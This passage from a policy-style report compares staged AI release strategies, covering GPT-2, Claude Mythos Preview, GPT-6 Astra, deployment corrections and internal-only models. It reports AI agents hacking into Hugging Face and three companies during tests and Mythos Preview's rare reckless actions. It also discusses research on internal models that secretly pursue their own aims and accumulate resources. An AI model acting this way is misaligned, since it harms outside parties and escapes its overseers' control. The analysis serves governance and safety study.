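Between stages, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sorts possible attackers into amateurs, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. Four universities and institutes also studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. They looked at whether readers believed its text, how terrorists might use it, what biases it had, and whether software could detect its output.

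OpenAI saw people discussing misuse but found no sign that they were writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussions, which had declined by mid-May, to media attention. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the next model, GPT-3, also links the discussions to media coverage and reports no successful use of language models by these attackers since then.

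This evidence mostly concerns amateurs and moderately skilled programmers, because OpenAI could read the places where they talk. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that well-funded groups are the most likely to have the means and motivation to misuse GPT-2, and are also the hardest to observe. OpenAI's November statement that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" is therefore least reliable for these groups.

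The partners' findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, although a person had picked some of the better samples. The figure for real articles from *The New York Times* was 83%.

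OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text from the largest model. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose 1 article in 100 is machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of human writing. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. If it were right 99.9% of the time on both kinds of article, about one alarm in 11 would be false.

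OpenAI cited the small rise in credibility over the previous version, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason for releasing the largest model. But the total rise from the 355-million-parameter version was 0.84, more than four times as much. Comparing each version only with the one before can make a large change look minor, as it can with an agent that changes in small steps. OpenAI had also not set a threshold for release. It said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plans, but it did not say how bad either would have to be.

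Replication limited how long OpenAI could usefully wait. Solaiman and colleagues concede that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the model from what OpenAI had already described. By August, Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

Many researchers disliked the decision from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academic language researchers reacted largely negatively, and that some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the decision slowed research without a real long-term effect on safety. According to VentureBeat, Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia said it would hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources but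 do little to stop malicious people from replicating the model. The digital rights group EFF worried that large private labs would come to see secrecy as acceptable, and urged OpenAI to give academics full access.

Others thought OpenAI was right to try a staged release. Dario Amodei, who then worked there, pointed out that the designers of Facebook and Twitter had not considered how those platforms might change democracy. Howard thought OpenAI had done the right thing but explained it poorly. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group OpenAI belonged to, called the staged release "a useful experiment" in MIT Technology Review.

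The critics seem to have been right that GPT-2 posed little immediate danger, at least from attackers anyone could observe. But OpenAI did not know that in February, and waiting nine months to find out was a fairly small sacrifice. Giving academics access sooner, as EFF suggested, would have made it smaller.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its employees on 24 February 2026, after the 24-hour review. Six weeks later, it announced that it would give the model to selected partners who maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity work only.

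Between these stages, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this ability to fix the flaws, and attackers could use it to break in. Anthropic therefore chose partners who could start on the repairs before attackers had similar tools. Because of what it found during internal use, the company made the outside release much smaller than usual.

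Anthropic was mainly concerned about what people would do with Mythos Preview. It judged the model its best-aligned so far by essentially every available measure, although the model's rare reckless actions could be serious. Anthropic could have spent an observation period looking only for such actions, found none, and still had good reason to withhold the model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks, did not require it to withhold the model. The company deserves credit for going further than its policy, but outsiders could not have predicted that decision from the policy, and it would be equally hard for them to predict a later decision to release a similar model.

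Anthropic planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview to release later models widely, with new safeguards. It has since released several Fable and Mythos models. Strong safeguards matter more in a wide release because the developer can no longer rely on selecting trustworthy users.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra in stages by ability. At first, only testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. This approach gives most people most of the benefit immediately, whereas withholding the whole model would also keep it from people who want help with an essay or a spreadsheet.

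Astra's clean record in OpenAI's tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident is much better evidence of what the model does on its own initiative than of what happens when a customer asks for a working attack. To open the cybersecurity abilities to everyone, OpenAI would need to show that its safeguards can stop attackers without turning away too many defenders, who often ask the same questions.

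### Anthropic's pause on general releases

In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches because of its misuse classifiers, the programs that check requests and answers for signs of harmful use. He explained that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

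The pause on releases will last until the classifiers improve, so it has no fixed length. It is separate from the six-week delay in pretraining and from the 14-day waiting period. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the pause may have started after that or may not cover updates to existing models.

A more capable model needs better classifiers because each missed request can do more harm. Suppose people send 10,000 malicious requests and a classifier misses 1% of them. If the old model can turn one missed request in 100 into a working attack, the 100 missed requests lead to one attack. If the new model succeeds half the time, they lead to 50. To bring that back down to one attack, the classifier could miss at most 0.02% of the requests.

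Anthropic could make its standard easier to check by publishing the share of harmful requests its classifiers must catch and the share of harmless ones they may block. The company will want to resume releases eventually, and committing to numbers now would make it harder to lower the standard later.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. He did not name the model in that passage, so it may or may not be one of those held back from customers. Decisions about internal deployment and customer release rest on different evidence, since better misuse classifiers would do little to stop a model from damaging Anthropic's own systems.

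### Five points of comparison

| Question | Pause before further self-modification | Staged release to users |
|---|---|---|
| What does each step widen? | What the system may change in itself or its successor | Who outside the company may use the model, and for what |
| Who could be harmed? | The developer and its customers, then anyone affected by later versions that inherit a fault | Users, and the people they attack or deceive |
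| Does the model stay fixed? | Yes, while developers observe it | Not necessarily |
| Can the developer undo a step? | Usually, until the change affects a successor or something outside the system | Usually for a model on its own servers; not for published weights |
| Who checks? | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The developer, partners and, after a wide release, anyone with access |

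The groups at risk overlap more than the table shows. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a company can harm outsiders with a model it has not released. A released model can also pass its faults to later models if developers train them on its output.

Observing a frozen version often gives clearer evidence than a staged release, where the model can change between stages. GPT-2's stages were four different models. Reports about the 355-million-parameter version helped OpenAI anticipate problems with the 774-million-parameter one, but could not reveal an ability that only the larger model had. With Mythos Preview, some of the evidence from internal use came from early versions that Anthropic's partners never received.

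Even if a lab freezes a released model, its customers can change the software around it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, imagine a company that raises the number of requests customers may send each hour. Some customers' agents, which used to hit the limit after a few minutes, now work well enough for wide use, and a political group soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government, all without any change to the model. A developer should therefore treat a large increase in a usage limit as a new stage, just as it would treat a new permission for a self-modifying agent.

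Outside checks are the main advantage of a wide release. Independent researchers can test a public model and publish their findings without the developer's permission, a freedom the evaluators embedded at OpenAI did not have. Outsiders often learn about internal testing only when the company chooses to tell them or when somebody asks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*.

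### What a developer can restrict after release

If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can still limit its use after customers have access. O'Brien and colleagues call such limits "deployment corrections" and list five kinds:

- blocking particular users or groups
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing features, filtering answers or shortening the text the model can take in
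- prohibiting certain uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shutting the model down, from withdrawing it from sale to destroying it

Developers can also apply these limits before a release and relax them later. Anthropic restricted both the users and the uses of Mythos Preview from the beginning, while OpenAI's plan for Astra restricted a set of abilities. Relaxing a limit is easier than imposing one on customers who have already built a business without it.

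A model can be hard to withdraw once customers depend on it. In the scenario above, the company restores the old limit within its normal emergency procedure but exempts approved customers such as emergency services, because cutting them off could endanger people. It spends several months finding the culprits and adding protections before raising the limit again. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers warn customers about possible restrictions in their contracts and arrange in advance what critical services will use instead.

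None of this works reliably once a developer publishes the weights. Filters and usage limits run on the developer's servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere without them. They can also train the model further to weaken its refusals, or pass it to others after the developer withdraws it. O'Brien and colleagues consider their restrictions largely unenforceable for such models. If GPT-2's largest version had turned out dangerous in December 2019, OpenAI could have removed it from its website but not from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

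A developer that wants to publish a model's weights should therefore offer the model on its own servers first, for long enough to see how people misuse it. This delays research that requires the weights and can't be done by sending the model questions. Giving a limited number of researchers access under an agreement, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, would let some of this research start sooner, though each additional copy of the weights raises the risk of a leak.

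Withdrawing a hosted model, like a rollback, does not take back what the model has already produced. For example, a competitor that trained its own model on thousands of the withdrawn model's answers keeps the benefit.

### Models that stay inside the company

A lab can withhold a model from customers and still use it in research. While the public could not use Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to keep monitoring how much the model contributed to its own AI research. The company's threshold for concern was two years' worth of progress in one year. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. METR's November estimate of the speed-up, regardless of cause, was close to the threshold.

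For anyone worried about self-modification, the main weakness of staged release is that a model can pass its faults on to its successor even if no customer ever uses it.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies may increasingly want to keep their strongest models for internal use. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at an AI company, so a model that can do their work may be worth more in the company's own labs than on the market. The leading company would gain the most from automating research, and could use that gain to extend its lead. Selling the model would show rivals what it can do. Stix and colleagues therefore think some of the most capable systems may never be used outside the companies that built them.

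Internal systems may also have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than the versions companies sell. Stix and colleagues are particularly concerned that researchers could assign AI development work to a model without knowing that it secretly pursues its own aims. The model could gain access to more and more resources while helping to build later models, and no one outside the company could notice.

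Events since 2025 only partly support their prediction. Companies have used some of their strongest models only internally for weeks or months, but they have also continued to release new ones. They need revenue to pay for computing power, and Anthropic has had to answer to shareholders since its stock market debut on 19 November 2026. The incentive to withhold models would become much stronger if automated research began to produce large gains quickly, because a few months of exclusive use could then be worth more than the lost sales.

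Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse, and its findings about software flaws make that explanation credible. However, a company that wanted to keep a model for its own research could give the same explanation. Customers could not tell the two cases apart, so regulators would need to look at how the company uses the model internally.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set rules for which employees may use an internal model and for what. A dedicated team would supervise its use, a board would oversee the decisions, and the company would share a system card with selected government agencies before internal deployment. They reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed laws and found that, in most cases, "deploy" could be read to cover internal use. A company could dispute that reading, so it would be better for legislators to mention internal use explicitly.

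Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block internal training or deployment as well as a commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That would remove a company's incentive, under rules that cover only public release, to avoid outside testing by keeping its most dangerous model to itself.

### What outside use reveals

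Outside users can reveal forms of misuse that a lab's employees probably would not attempt. Suppose one person in 100,000 would try to use a model for a serious crime. Five million customers would include about 50 such people, while a staff of 5,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including even one. The lab can hire testers to imitate criminals, but they may not think of the same methods or persist for as long.

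Some risks also arise only when a model interacts with other systems. O'Brien and colleagues mention harmful interactions with models and organisations that the developer has never tested, and attacks on critical infrastructure that relies on a model. Other risks take time to develop. If a company replaces most of its maintenance engineers with an AI system, it may not discover what expertise it has lost until the system fails a year later.

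Wide use also reveals unexpected benefits. Within months of GPT-2's first release, people had used it to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry. These uses made OpenAI more confident that the larger versions would be beneficial. A decision based only on a list of possible harms would not have taken these benefits into account.

However, outside use is not always more informative than internal use, as the uneventful pilot of Mythos Preview with partners showed. Millions of short chatbot conversations would also reveal little about how the same model behaves when it writes training code for its successor, because ordinary customers don't train frontier models.
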